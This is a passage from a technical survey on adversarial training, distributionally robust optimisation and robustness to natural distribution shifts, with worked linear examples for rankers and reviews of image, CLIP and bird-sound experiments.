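Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so no finite budget contains all of it. Since NDCG lies between 0 and 1, the draws outside the budget can lower the average by at most their probability:

$$R_{\text{noise}} \ \ge\ R_{\text{adv}} - \Pr(\|\eta\|>\varepsilon).$$

In the earlier example with 400 features and $\sigma=0.025$ per feature, the noise on one item has a typical length of 0.5. An $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5 therefore contains about half of the noise draws, while a budget of 0.6 misses fewer than one in ten million. An $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 contains about 97.5% of them.

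Containment is a very demanding way to secure robustness to noise, because noise of this length barely changes the scorer's output in that example. The guarantee also covers only noise within the ball, and extending it to longer noise requires an assumption about the shape of the decision boundary, such as linearity.

### Training against a ball of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst distribution in a chosen set, which its users call the ambiguity set. A common choice is a ball in the Wasserstein distance. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain this distance as the least cost of turning one pile of dirt into another. For order $p$ it is

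$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(z,z')\sim\pi}\,\|z-z'\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all ways of pairing examples from $P$ with examples from $Q$. Training on the empirical distribution $\hat P$ of the data then becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \sup_{Q:\,W_p(Q,\hat P)\le\rho}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,L(\theta,x,y).$$

The radius $\rho$ limits how far the adversary may move the data. Researchers often give label changes an infinite cost, so the adversary can move only the features. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues, 2021) points out that, with this cost, a ball of order $\infty$ is equivalent to an ordinary perturbation budget for each example. Adversarial training is therefore one kind of distributionally robust optimisation.

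An order-1 ball instead limits the average movement. If a crawler loses the link counts for 2% of pages and that feature falls from 0.9 to 0 on each of them, the largest movement is 0.9 and the average is 0.018. An order-1 ball of radius 0.02 contains this shift, but an order-$\infty$ ball would need a radius of 0.9.

### Why the worst case becomes a penalty on the weights

The inner maximum of the order-1 problem has a simple form for a linear scorer with the pairwise loss $\log(1+e^{-w^\top z})$, where $z=x_i-x_j$ is the better item's features minus the worse item's. Moving $z$ by $\delta$ lowers the score gap $w^\top z$ by at most $\|w\|_q\|\delta\|_p$. The slope of the loss with respect to this gap is at most 1 in absolute value, so the loss rises by at most the same amount. If the average movement is at most $\rho$, the average loss rises by at most $\rho\|w\|_q$.

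The adversary can get as close to this bound as it likes. It leaves most pairs alone and moves a tiny fraction of them extremely far in the worst direction, where the model has them so badly out of order that the slope is almost 1. Training against the whole ball is therefore the same as minimising

$$\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\big(1+e^{-w^\top z_k}\big)+\rho\,\|w\|_q.$$

Kuhn and colleagues state this equivalence for the logistic loss and two versions of the hinge loss, if features can take any value and labels cannot change. For percentile features, which stay between 0 and 1, the penalty is only an upper bound, because the adversary cannot move a document arbitrarily far. For smooth nonlinear models, *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization and Variation Regularization* (2017) derives an approximate version that penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the data.

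How much each scorer is penalised depends on the norm. An $\ell_2$ ball penalises the earlier scorers A and B equally, but an $\ell_\infty$ ball penalises B 20 times as much as A because B spreads its weight over 400 features.

### Which natural shifts lie in the ball

If the ball's radius $\rho$ is too small, the ball leaves out the distribution the model will encounter, and if it is too large, the model becomes needlessly cautious. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the excess loss under the new distribution. For ordinary training, the bound grows with the distance between the training distribution and the new one. For robust training, it grows only with the part of that distance that lies beyond the edge of the ball, but it includes a penalty that rises with $\rho$. Because these are upper bounds,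 they do not prove that the robust model does better on any given shift. They do suggest that it is valuable to know the size of the shift in advance, which a company entering a new country seldom does.

Whether a guarantee covers a shift depends on how distance is measured as well as on the radius. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) certifies image classifiers against changes in colour, hue, and brightness and saturation. A visible colour change is very large in $\ell_2$ pixel distance, so the paper measures the change by the parameters of the transformation instead. The model applies one random transformation to each input before classifying it. With Gaussian randomisation of standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of average size $\epsilon$ can change accuracy by at most $\mathrm{erf}(\epsilon/(2\sqrt{2}\sigma))$, which is about 20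 percentage points when $\epsilon$ is half of $\sigma$.

A similar distance would suit some shifts in ranking. If a site's traffic doubles, every raw click count doubles and may change by thousands on average. The same shift is only 0.69 when measured by the natural logarithm of the common factor. A well-chosen ball could plausibly contain ordinary noise and rounding, gradual growth and mild price changes.

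Changes in the relation between features and labels are a bigger problem. An adversary who can move only features can still produce such a change, but often has to move them a long way. A ball large enough to let relevant and irrelevant documents swap features contains data on which the relation is reversed, and no ranker can do well on both that data and the original. Changes in this relation are common in tables of numerical features, which many rankers use. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that these changes were the most common kind. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) notes that robust training methods, including distributionally robust optimisation, have proved ineffective on real tabular shifts.

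*Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) describes modelling how shifts arise through the causes of the variables, as an alternative to distance balls. This approach allows large changes in some directions and small ones in others, but the causal model needs justification.

### How adversarial training can raise reliance on spurious features

Outside the ball, adversarial training may even make a model worse. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) proves how this can happen in linear regression. The target $Y$ is a weighted sum of core features plus random noise with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and the link between the core features and $Y$ holds in every setting. The spurious features correlate with the core features but add no information about $Y$ once the core features are known, so ordinary regression with enough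 data gives them zero weight.

Write $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\theta^{\text{opt}}$ for the true ones and $\Sigma$ for the covariance of the features. All variables are Gaussian, so the ordinary prediction error is Gaussian with variance

$$\sigma_\theta^2=(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})^\top\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{\text{opt}})+\sigma_w^2.$$

An adversary with budget $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_p$ norm can move the prediction by up to $\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q$, and will move it away from the target. The absolute error grows by exactly this amount. Squaring the new error and averaging, with the fact that a Gaussian error has mean absolute value $c_1\sigma_\theta$, gives the adversarial loss

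$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi},\quad c_2=1-c_1^2.$$

Minimising this loss means trading accuracy against the size of the weights. With an $\ell_2$ budget, two weights of 0.5 have a norm of 0.71, whereas a single weight of 1 has a norm of 1. Moving some weight from a core feature to a correlated spurious one therefore makes the model harder to attack but somewhat less accurate. Moayeri and colleagues explain this as a game: if the model uses only core features, the adversary uses the whole budget on them, which makes the untouched spurious features more useful.

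### A worked case

Let the target equal one core feature plus noise of variance 0.01. A spurious feature has a correlation of 0.8 with the core feature, both have unit variance, and the adversary has an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5. For weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the ordinary squared error is

$$0.2^2+0.2^2-2(0.8)(0.2)(0.2)+0.01=0.026.$$

The norm of these weights is 0.825, so the formula gives an adversarial loss of 0.302. The table compares them with other choices.

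| Weights (core, spurious) | Adversarial loss | Squared error, correlation intact | Squared error, correlation gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), ordinary training | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| (0.93, 0), best core-only | 0.322 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.302 | 0.026 | 0.090 |
| (0.80, 0.15), adversarial optimum | 0.292 | 0.025 | 0.073 |

Adversarial training favors both sets of weights that use the spurious feature. When the correlation disappears, the squared error of (0.8, 0.2) more than triples, because the spurious feature no longer makes up for the missing weight on the core feature and now adds unrelated variation. The model also loses its advantage under attack, with an adversarial loss of 0.457 on the new data, while the core-only model's loss stays at 0.322.

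Squared error partly overstates the damage to a ranker, because lowering the core weight from 1 to 0.93 increases regression error but does not change the order of items. The spurious weight does change the order. With weights (0.8, 0.2), the scorer orders 4.0% of random pairs differently from the core feature, and this share rises to 7.8% when the correlation vanishes.

Training with random noise also favours spreading the weights across features, because adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to each feature adds $s^2\|\theta\|_2^2$ to the squared error. With two features, noise of typical length 0.5 has $s^2=0.125$, and the best weights are about (0.78, 0.16), close to those from adversarial training. When the number of features $d$ is large, the two methods no longer give similar weights, because noise of the same length has a variance of only $0.25/d$ per feature and barely penalises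 the weights.

Moayeri and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with two core and three spurious features. Larger $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ budgets increased the share of squared weight on the spurious features. They then broke the correlations by randomly changing the coefficients that generate the spurious features. Adversarially trained models that could use all the features degraded more than models restricted to the core ones. They also report that many adversarially trained image classifiers rely more on backgrounds.

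### Why the $\ell_\infty$ norm and feature scale matter

An $\ell_\infty$ adversary can change every feature by the full $\varepsilon$ at once, so spreading the weights gives no protection. The penalty depends on the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.2). With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.5, the adversarial loss is 0.340 for the core-only model (1, 0) and 0.405 for (0.8, 0.2).

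In this example, the spurious feature enters the $\ell_\infty$ solution once its scale exceeds $1/0.8=1.25$ times that of the core feature. When the scales are equal, adding a small spurious weight to a core-only model recovers 0.8 times as much of the lost accuracy as the same increase in core weight. Both changes incur the same penalty, so the model should not use the spurious feature at all. Multiplying the spurious feature by 1.5 raises the ratio to $0.8\times1.5=1.2$, so the model should then use it. Moayeri and colleagues find the same dependence on scale in their simulations.

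A feature's scale depends partly on preprocessing. If a raw click count runs into the thousands and a text-matching score lies between 0 and 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 can badly distort the matching score but barely changes the click count. Adversarial training then strongly favors reliance on clicks. Percentile features with many distinct values have nearly equal spreads, which removes most of this effect.

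### Conditions under which $\ell_\infty$ perturbations help

In Moayeri and colleagues' regression problem, adversarial training cannot reduce reliance on spurious features because ordinary training already ignores them. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) studies a classification problem in which the core feature is only noisy evidence of the label, so the spurious feature adds information and an ordinarily trained classifier uses it.

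The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The core feature is Gaussian with mean $y\mu_1$. The spurious feature has mean $y\mu_2$ with probability $\zeta$ and $-y\mu_2$ otherwise, so $\zeta$ measures the strength of the correlation in training. The separability $m_n=\mu_n^\top\Sigma_n^{-1}\mu_n$ measures how easily a classifier can tell the two values of attribute $n$ apart. On clean data the best linear classifier has weights $(\Sigma_1^{-1}\mu_1,\ c\,\Sigma_2^{-1}\mu_2)$, where $c$ solves

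$$c=\tanh\!\Big(\tfrac12\log\tfrac{\zeta}{1-\zeta}-\frac{m_1m_2c}{m_1+c^2m_2}\Big).$$

If $\zeta=\tfrac12$, then $c=0$ and the classifier ignores the spurious feature. A stronger correlation raises $c$.

Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes at every step, so Wang and colleagues replace it with two stages. They fit a classifier to clean data, use it to perturb the training data once, and fit a second classifier to the perturbed data. They then compare the two classifiers' accuracy on clean test data with $\zeta=\tfrac12$, where the spurious feature is useless.

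With a budget of 0.01, both $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ perturbations can lower this accuracy when the correlation is severe and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature. When the correlation is moderate, $\ell_\infty$ perturbations raise accuracy over a wide range of separabilities. They can also raise it when the correlation is severe if the core feature is more separable.

This happens because the perturbation moves both features by $\varepsilon$ towards the wrong class, which reduces the weaker average signal by a larger proportion. With one dimension and unit variance per feature, the core feature's average signal falls from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_1-\varepsilon$, and the spurious feature's from $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2$ to $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2-\varepsilon$. For a classifier fitted by least squares, relative reliance on the spurious feature falls exactly when $(2\zeta-1)\mu_2<\mu_1$.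 Wang and colleagues' classifier maximises accuracy instead, which shifts this threshold somewhat.

Solving their two-stage model for a larger budget of 0.1 gives the following accuracies on the balanced test data.

| $\zeta$ | $\mu_1$ (core) | $\mu_2$ (spurious) | Clean training | $\ell_\infty$-perturbed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 83.1% | 83.4% |
| 0.95 | 2 | 1 | 96.4% | 96.5% |
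| 0.95 | 1 | 2 | 63.0% | 57.9% |

The loss in these three cases is larger than the gains, which are tiny. A team that doesn't know which case it is in has little reason to expect a large benefit from the favourable ones.

Wang and colleagues also ran the two-stage procedure and standard adversarial training on synthetic data with two features, and the patterns matched the theory. Their proofs do not cover standard adversarial training, and they note that separability is hard to measure in real data.

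### Clicks and relevance in a ranker

Clicks show how hard these results are to apply. Users click on a document partly because it is relevant and partly because the previous ranker placed it near the top. The link between clicks and relevance is likely to hold on a new site, but the link between clicks and the old ranking may not. Both effects contribute to the same number, whereas Moayeri and colleagues assume separate core and spurious features, a limitation they acknowledge. Shifting weight away from clicks would discard some useful signal along with the spurious part.

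Clicks also usually add information that the text features lack, so an ordinary ranker already relies on them. This resembles Wang and colleagues' setting more than Moayeri and colleagues', and adversarial training could raise or lower the weight on clicks, depending on the norm, the scales and the strength of the correlation. It would change little if all features were uncorrelated and had equal variance. Mehrabi and colleagues show that in linear regression with an order-2 Wasserstein adversary and $\ell_2$ distance, the robust solution is then the ordinary weights multiplied by a constant, or zero. Unless the weights are zero, this scaling leaves the order of items unchanged.

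The adversary's access to individual features can matter more than the norm. Suppose the spurious feature in the worked case is clicks, and sellers can buy fake clicks but cannot alter the core feature. The budget then penalises only the weight on clicks, and the best weights are (1, 0), which are also the weights that still work when the correlation breaks. If sellers can alter only the core feature, for example by rewriting their product text, the best weights become about (0.69, 0.25), which rely more on clicks than before. Applying one budget to all 700 features can therefore have the opposite effect from limiting it to the features that sellers control.

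These calculations assume linear models, and the regression results also assume squared error and unlimited data. A listwise loss gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking, and a neural or tree-based ranker may use clicks only for some queries. The results refute the general claim that adversarial training must improve a ranker under natural shifts, but they do not show that it usually makes one worse.

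## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

The linear calculations do not show what adversarial training does to a real network. The most direct way to find out is to train the same architecture on the same data by different methods, then run several robustness tests on each network. Any differences in the results come from the training method or from chance, such as the random starting weights. Researchers have mostly done this with image classifiers because public benchmarks of corrupted images and public adversarially trained networks exist.

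### Three training methods and fifteen corruptions

Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, networks they trained on noisy images, and the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues released. For noise training, they added Gaussian noise whose strength they drew at random between 0 and a limit, such as 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. They then measured accuracy on Hendrycks and Dietterich's 15 corruptions.

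| Accuracy (%) | Ordinary | Adversarial | Noise (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Reduced contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Reduced contrast, severest level | 85.7 | 55.3 | 19.4 |

Adversarial training and noise training both helped greatly against noise, and noise training helped more. Adversarial training did better than noise training on all five kinds of blur, but it beat the ordinary network on only three. Both methods made performance considerably worse on fog and reduced contrast.

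Lower accuracy on clean images explains only a small part of that damage. The adversarially trained network classifies about 87% of clean images correctly, compared with about 95% for the ordinary network. The gap is still 8 points at the mildest contrast level, but it grows to 30 points at the most severe.

Noise training also made the network harder to attack with PGD, though less so than adversarial training did. *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) likewise reports that stronger training noise gives more resistance to attacks, which fits the linear picture.

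Handwritten digits are the exception. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained digit network was 78.2% accurate under Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under pepper noise, which overwrites about a fifth of the pixels, the accuracies were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ford and colleagues attribute this to thresholding. Digit images are almost entirely black and white, so a network can resist small attacks by rounding every pixel to black or white. A threshold of 0.5, for example, removes any smaller change to a black pixel, but Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.3$ pushes about 5% of black pixels past it.

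Training on noise can also produce narrow robustness. Ford and colleagues trained a network on noisy ImageNet photographs, which raised its accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on photographs with Gaussian noise added just before classification. (They had no suitable adversarially trained ImageNet network to compare it with.) The public benchmark stores its noisy photographs as compressed JPEG files, and on those files accuracy rose by less than 4 points, from 36.6% to 40.3%. At the highest noise level, compression alone cut the noise-trained network's accuracy from 57% to 10%, although a person can hardly see the difference. A random-noise test can therefore badly overstate robustness even to noise if the noisy images in actual use go through another processing step, such as compression.

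### The choice of average and of baseline

Whether adversarial training improves overall robustness to corruptions depends on how one averages the results. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) reports that it raised average accuracy on the 15 corruptions from 77.3% to 81.0%. But the adversarially trained network's mean corruption error was 108, worse than the ordinary network's 100. This measure divides a network's error on each corruption by the ordinary network's error and averages the ratios as percentages.

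Shot noise and fog show why the two measures disagree. Adversarial training cut the error on shot noise from 32.3% to 17.3% but raised the error on fog from 10.0% to 27.4%. In percentage points, the two changes nearly cancel. The ratios of new error to old are 0.53 and 2.73, which average 1.63. Averaging ratios gives more weight to increases in error where the ordinary network seldom failed.

The measured effect of adversarial training also depends on the baseline. The adversarially trained network averages 77.0% on reduced contrast in both papers, but the ordinary network scores 92.2% in Ford and colleagues' table and 82.3% in Yin and colleagues'. Adversarial training therefore lowers accuracy by 15 points in one comparison and 5 in the other. With a single network per method, a 5-point effect on one corruption may be mostly luck, but the changes of 20 points or more on noise are much harder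 to dismiss.

### The frequency explanation

Yin and colleagues investigated why accuracy improves on some corruptions and falls on others. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency waves change slowly across the image and carry broad areas of light and colour, while high-frequency waves change from pixel to pixel and carry fine detail. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies. Gaussian noise spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly alter the low ones. The researchers hypothesised that noise training and adversarial training both make a network ignore fine detail and rely on the low frequencies, which improves accuracy when a corruption damages the detail and reduces it when the corruption damages the low frequencies.

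Yin and colleagues added a single wave of $\ell_2$ norm 4 to each of 1,000 test images, recorded the error rate, and repeated this for every frequency. The ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. The other two networks withstood high frequencies far better but did slightly worse on the very lowest. When the researchers confined random noise to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the others.

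Next, they measured how much of each corruption lies in the high frequencies. If $C(X)$ is the corrupted version of image $X$ and $H$ is a filter that keeps only high frequencies, the share is

$$\frac{\|H(C(X)-X)\|^2}{\|C(X)-X\|^2}.$$

The larger this share, the more both training methods tended to improve accuracy on the corruption.

In the most convincing test of the mechanism, Yin and colleagues put a filter that removes fine detail in front of a network and trained the network in the ordinary way, without noise or an adversary. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur and from 67.7% to 74.5% on shot noise. It fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on reduced contrast. Noise and adversarial training produce the same pattern of gains and losses, but the filter's average accuracy of 83.0% is higher than that of adversarial training. Yin and colleagues expect a search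 confined to low frequencies to find errors easily, so the filter is unlikely to stop an attacker. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, averaged 86.1% on corruptions and lowered accuracy on only one of the 15. Good performance on corruptions evidently does not require worst-case training.

The explanation fails on one prediction. Yin and colleagues built "fog noise", random noise with the same typical strength as fog at every frequency, and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected, but its accuracy on the most severe real fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. They suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but not low ones, because low frequencies hold most of the content of a photograph. Another likely reason is that fog noise matches the strength of each wave in fog but not how the waves line up, so it is random,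 while fog is a coherent haze. In either case, two changes with similar summary statistics can affect a network very differently.

Linear regression shows a similar preference. With uncorrelated features and training noise of variance 0.1, a feature of variance 1 keeps 91% of the weight it would have without noise, and a feature of variance 0.01 keeps 9%. Noise training can therefore make a ranker with unscaled features rely more on click counts, much as an $\ell_\infty$ budget does.

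### Corrupted images and broken correlations

Moayeri and colleagues tested their theorem on spurious features on real networks. They used 20 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two network sizes (ResNet-18 and ResNet-50), two norms and five perturbation budgets per norm, along with an ordinary network of each size. They compared a benchmark of corrupted ImageNet photographs with ObjectNet, for which people photographed household objects in their own homes, from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

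Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy, so Moayeri and colleagues looked at the ratio of accuracy under shift to accuracy on clean ImageNet. The ratio was roughly constant across all the networks for corrupted images, but on ObjectNet it was lower for the adversarially trained ones. They conclude that adversarial training does extra harm only when a shift breaks spurious correlations.

With a constant ratio, any loss of clean accuracy brings a proportional loss of accuracy on corrupted images. At the largest $\ell_2$ budget, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 75.8% to 56.1%, so its accuracy on corrupted images must also have fallen by about a quarter. The average gain that Ford and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 did not carry over to this larger dataset.

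ObjectNet alone cannot show that backgrounds are responsible, because it also changes the viewpoint and rotation of the objects. The ImageNet-9 benchmark isolates the background by cutting objects out of their images and pasting them onto new backgrounds. In one version the background comes from another image of the same class, and in the other it comes from a random image. Both versions contain the same pasting artefacts, so the difference in accuracy measures how much a network depends on the match between object and background.

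Switching to random backgrounds cut accuracy by 9.7% in relative terms for the ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for the one with the largest $\ell_2$ budget. In absolute terms, nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks had a larger drop than their baselines.

The Waterbirds dataset allows a similar comparison. Its images show land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. Moayeri and colleagues trained only a new final layer on top of each network, which preserved the features from adversarial training, and tested on an even mixture of matching and mismatched images. All the $\ell_2$ networks and 60% of the $\ell_\infty$ networks lost more accuracy on mismatched images than the ordinary networks did. Unlike blur or noise, this test leaves the bird and the background intact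 and changes only their pairing, so a network that ignored backgrounds would have almost no accuracy gap between matching and mismatched images.

In a further experiment, they changed the data instead of the training method. They tinted CIFAR-10 images so that half of the classes were usually slightly redder and the other half greener, then trained networks in the ordinary way. Accuracy under attack increased as the tint became more reliable, as long as the test images kept the tint. This increase was up to four times as large as the increase on clean images. A spurious feature can thus make a network harder to attack, which is the incentive that the theorem describes.

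These results match the theory in the direction of the effect and in its greater strength under the $\ell_2$ norm, but they do not prove that the theorem's mechanism causes the effect. An adversarially trained network that ignores fine detail may also rely on backgrounds simply because it extracts less information about the bird, and none of these experiments separates the two explanations. Moayeri and colleagues found the same $\ell_2$ pattern in six further architectures, but some wider networks with $\ell_\infty$ training appeared to rely on backgrounds less than ordinary ones. Their theorem does not explain that reduction, though the classification model of Wang and colleagues allows it.

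### Current vision models

Many vision systems now start from a large pretrained network such as CLIP, which learned from captioned images and can classify pictures from datasets it never trained on. *R-TPT* (2025) notes that CLIP copes with natural shifts, but an attack in the paper's tests reduced a version of CLIP to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, so robustness to natural shifts does not guarantee robustness to attacks.

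Training CLIP to resist adversarial attacks can lower its accuracy on clean images from a broader dataset. *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares versions of CLIP that were further trained adversarially on Tiny ImageNet, a small set of photographs. Clean accuracy on full ImageNet fell from 59.7% to between 27.8% and 48.8%, depending on the method and budget. Some of this loss may come from further training on a narrow dataset, whether or not that training is adversarial. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) found that further training on Tiny ImageNet made CLIP somewhat less sensitive to pixel changes even when the training images were clean.

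Comparing budgets within each method removes that problem because the training images stay the same. For all three methods in *Diversifying Counterattacks*, quadrupling the budget had opposite effects on two new datasets. It lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by a further 7 to 8 points but raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.5 to 4 points.

The benefits of training on random corruptions remain narrow in newer architectures. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) fine-tuned transformers on either blurred or noisy images. Each model improved only on the type of corruption it was trained on, and performance on clean images barely changed. Despite the title, the experiment tests noise training rather than adversarial training in the usual sense, because the corruptions do not depend on the model.

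*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) adapted 40 pretrained networks to six small datasets with two adversarial training losses, then measured accuracy on clean images, under attacks in three norms and under 11 common corruptions. The networks' rankings on these five tests had an average correlation of 0.795, but this average uses the absolute value of each correlation, so a strong trade-off would count the same as strong agreement. Every network also had adversarial training, so the result shows which pretrained networks do well on all five tests, not what adversarial training changed.

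### Gains on bird sounds

The clearest gain under a natural shift comes from audio. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained networks on recordings that people had made of individual birds, then tested them on recordings from fixed microphones in the field, with wind, other noise and several species calling at once. The networks receive each recording as an image of its frequencies over time.

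Their main measure is close to a ranking measure. For each species, it sorts the recordings by the network's score and is higher when those containing the species are nearer the top. It then averages over species. Across seven field datasets, adversarial training raised the average from 0.38 to 0.41 for a standard convolutional network, and from 0.38 to 0.42 for one that compares sounds with learned prototypes. The second network gained most on a noisy dataset with many overlapping calls, from 0.25 to 0.32, and gained nothing on a dataset where it already scored 0.68.

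Heinrich and colleagues also estimated how far each field dataset had shifted from its training data. The gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.43 for this kind of training and 0.75 for a variant that attacks the network's internal representation. With seven datasets, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level, so both results are weak evidence of a trend.

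It is unclear which part of the training improved the scores. Besides perturbing the sounds, the method perturbs the network's weights and penalises differences between the outputs for clean and perturbed sounds, and the baseline does none of this. A version with random perturbations of the same size would have shown whether choosing the worst case matters. All the scores come from field recordings, so the networks may simply have become better at recognising birds in general.

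The trained networks were not very robust to attacks, either. Heinrich and colleagues trained them using a single-step attack with a budget of 0.1. Under a multi-step attack on the network's predictions with a budget of only 0.05, the robustness score, which is 1 when an attack does no harm, was below 0.01. At a budget of 0.01, adversarial training raised the prototype network's score from 0.03 to 0.15. The experiment shows that a form of adversarial training can help under a natural shift, but high $R_{\text{adv}}$ cannot be the reason, because these networks did not have it at budgets near the one used in training.

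### Ordinary accuracy and the choice of budget

The results of adversarial training vary widely with its settings. For Moayeri and colleagues' ResNet-50, the smallest $\ell_2$ budget lowered clean accuracy by less than 2 points and the largest by almost 20. The background gaps grew almost steadily with the budget, and the contrast between 18.9% and 9.7% comes from the largest budget. Noise training is just as sensitive to its setting. When Ford and colleagues raised the noise limit from 0.1 to 0.4, average accuracy on the 15 corruptions fell from 81.2%, which is better than the ordinary network, to 74.7%, which is worse.

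Heinrich and colleagues chose their budget by its results on a separate field dataset, which resembles the shift they cared about. This is sensible when such data exist, and it may explain part of why their results differ from those of image experiments that use a fixed list of budgets. A team without labelled data from the new setting cannot tune the budget this way.

Comparing networks with different clean accuracy also requires an assumption. Moayeri and colleagues divide by clean accuracy, which is fair only if accuracy under shift normally falls in proportion to it. One could instead compare their ResNet-50 adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, which has 70.4% clean accuracy, with the ordinary ResNet-18, which has 69.8%. That removes most of the accuracy difference but introduces a difference in size. Measuring how accuracy under shift usually varies with clean accuracy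 requires many ordinary networks, and their main comparison had two.

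## Comparisons across hundreds of image classifiers

With enough ordinary networks, researchers can measure how accuracy under a shift varies with clean accuracy instead of assuming that the two are proportional. They plot each network's accuracy on the shifted test set against its accuracy on the usual test set, fit a trend to the ordinary networks, and look for other networks that lie above it.

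### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues call the height above this trend effective robustness. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the clean accuracy of network $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its accuracy under the shift, and $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy that the trend predicts at clean accuracy $x$. Then

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

They fit the trend as a straight line after transforming each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which keeps the predictions between 0 and 100%.

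Suppose ordinary networks with a clean accuracy of 76% usually score 64% on a new test set, and those with 66% usually score 53%. Adversarial training lowers one network's clean accuracy from 76% to 66% and its accuracy on the new test set from 64% to 57%. Its effective robustness is +4 points, because it scores 57% where an ordinary network with the same clean accuracy would usually score 53%. But its accuracy on the new test set fell by 7 points, so the ordinary version is the better choice. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy on the new test set relative robustness, and argue that a useful method should improve both measures.

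They fitted their trends to 78 ordinary ImageNet networks. Clean accuracy explained practically all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2 ($r^2 = 1.00$), a new test set collected by the same procedure as the original, and 95% of the variation on ObjectNet. Controlling for clean accuracy can reverse the apparent effect of network size. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger networks did better under shift, but within one family of transformers the correlation between size and shifted accuracy was −0.36 after controlling for clean accuracy.

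The method needs networks with a range of clean accuracies. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares blood cell classifiers that all scored between 0.98 and 0.997 on ordinary data. In such a narrow range, the slope of the trend is almost arbitrary, and effective robustness ranks the classifiers in mostly the same order as their accuracy on the shifted data. A team whose rankers all have about the same NDCG would have the same problem, but it could compare their NDCG on the new data instead.

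### Artificial changes as a guide to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Of these networks, 86 used a method meant to make them robust, such as adversarial training or special data augmentation. The researchers excluded the ordinary networks and tested whether effective robustness to artificial changes predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for common corruptions and −0.05 for PGD attacks.

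Such a link is hard to find on ImageNetV2 because even the notable outliers lay only 1 or 2 points above the trend, which leaves little to predict. But Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions on their other natural shifts. No single artificial test was a consistent predictor either. Resistance to attacks best predicted stability across neighbouring video frames, while robustness to some corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, better predicted accuracy on new collections of photographs. Even so, networks trained on blurred or brightened images had little effective robustness on those collections.

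Artificial tests may better predict robustness to natural shifts when they cover many kinds of perturbation. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* cites a 2021 study by Laugros and colleagues that found a much stronger link with these broader tests.

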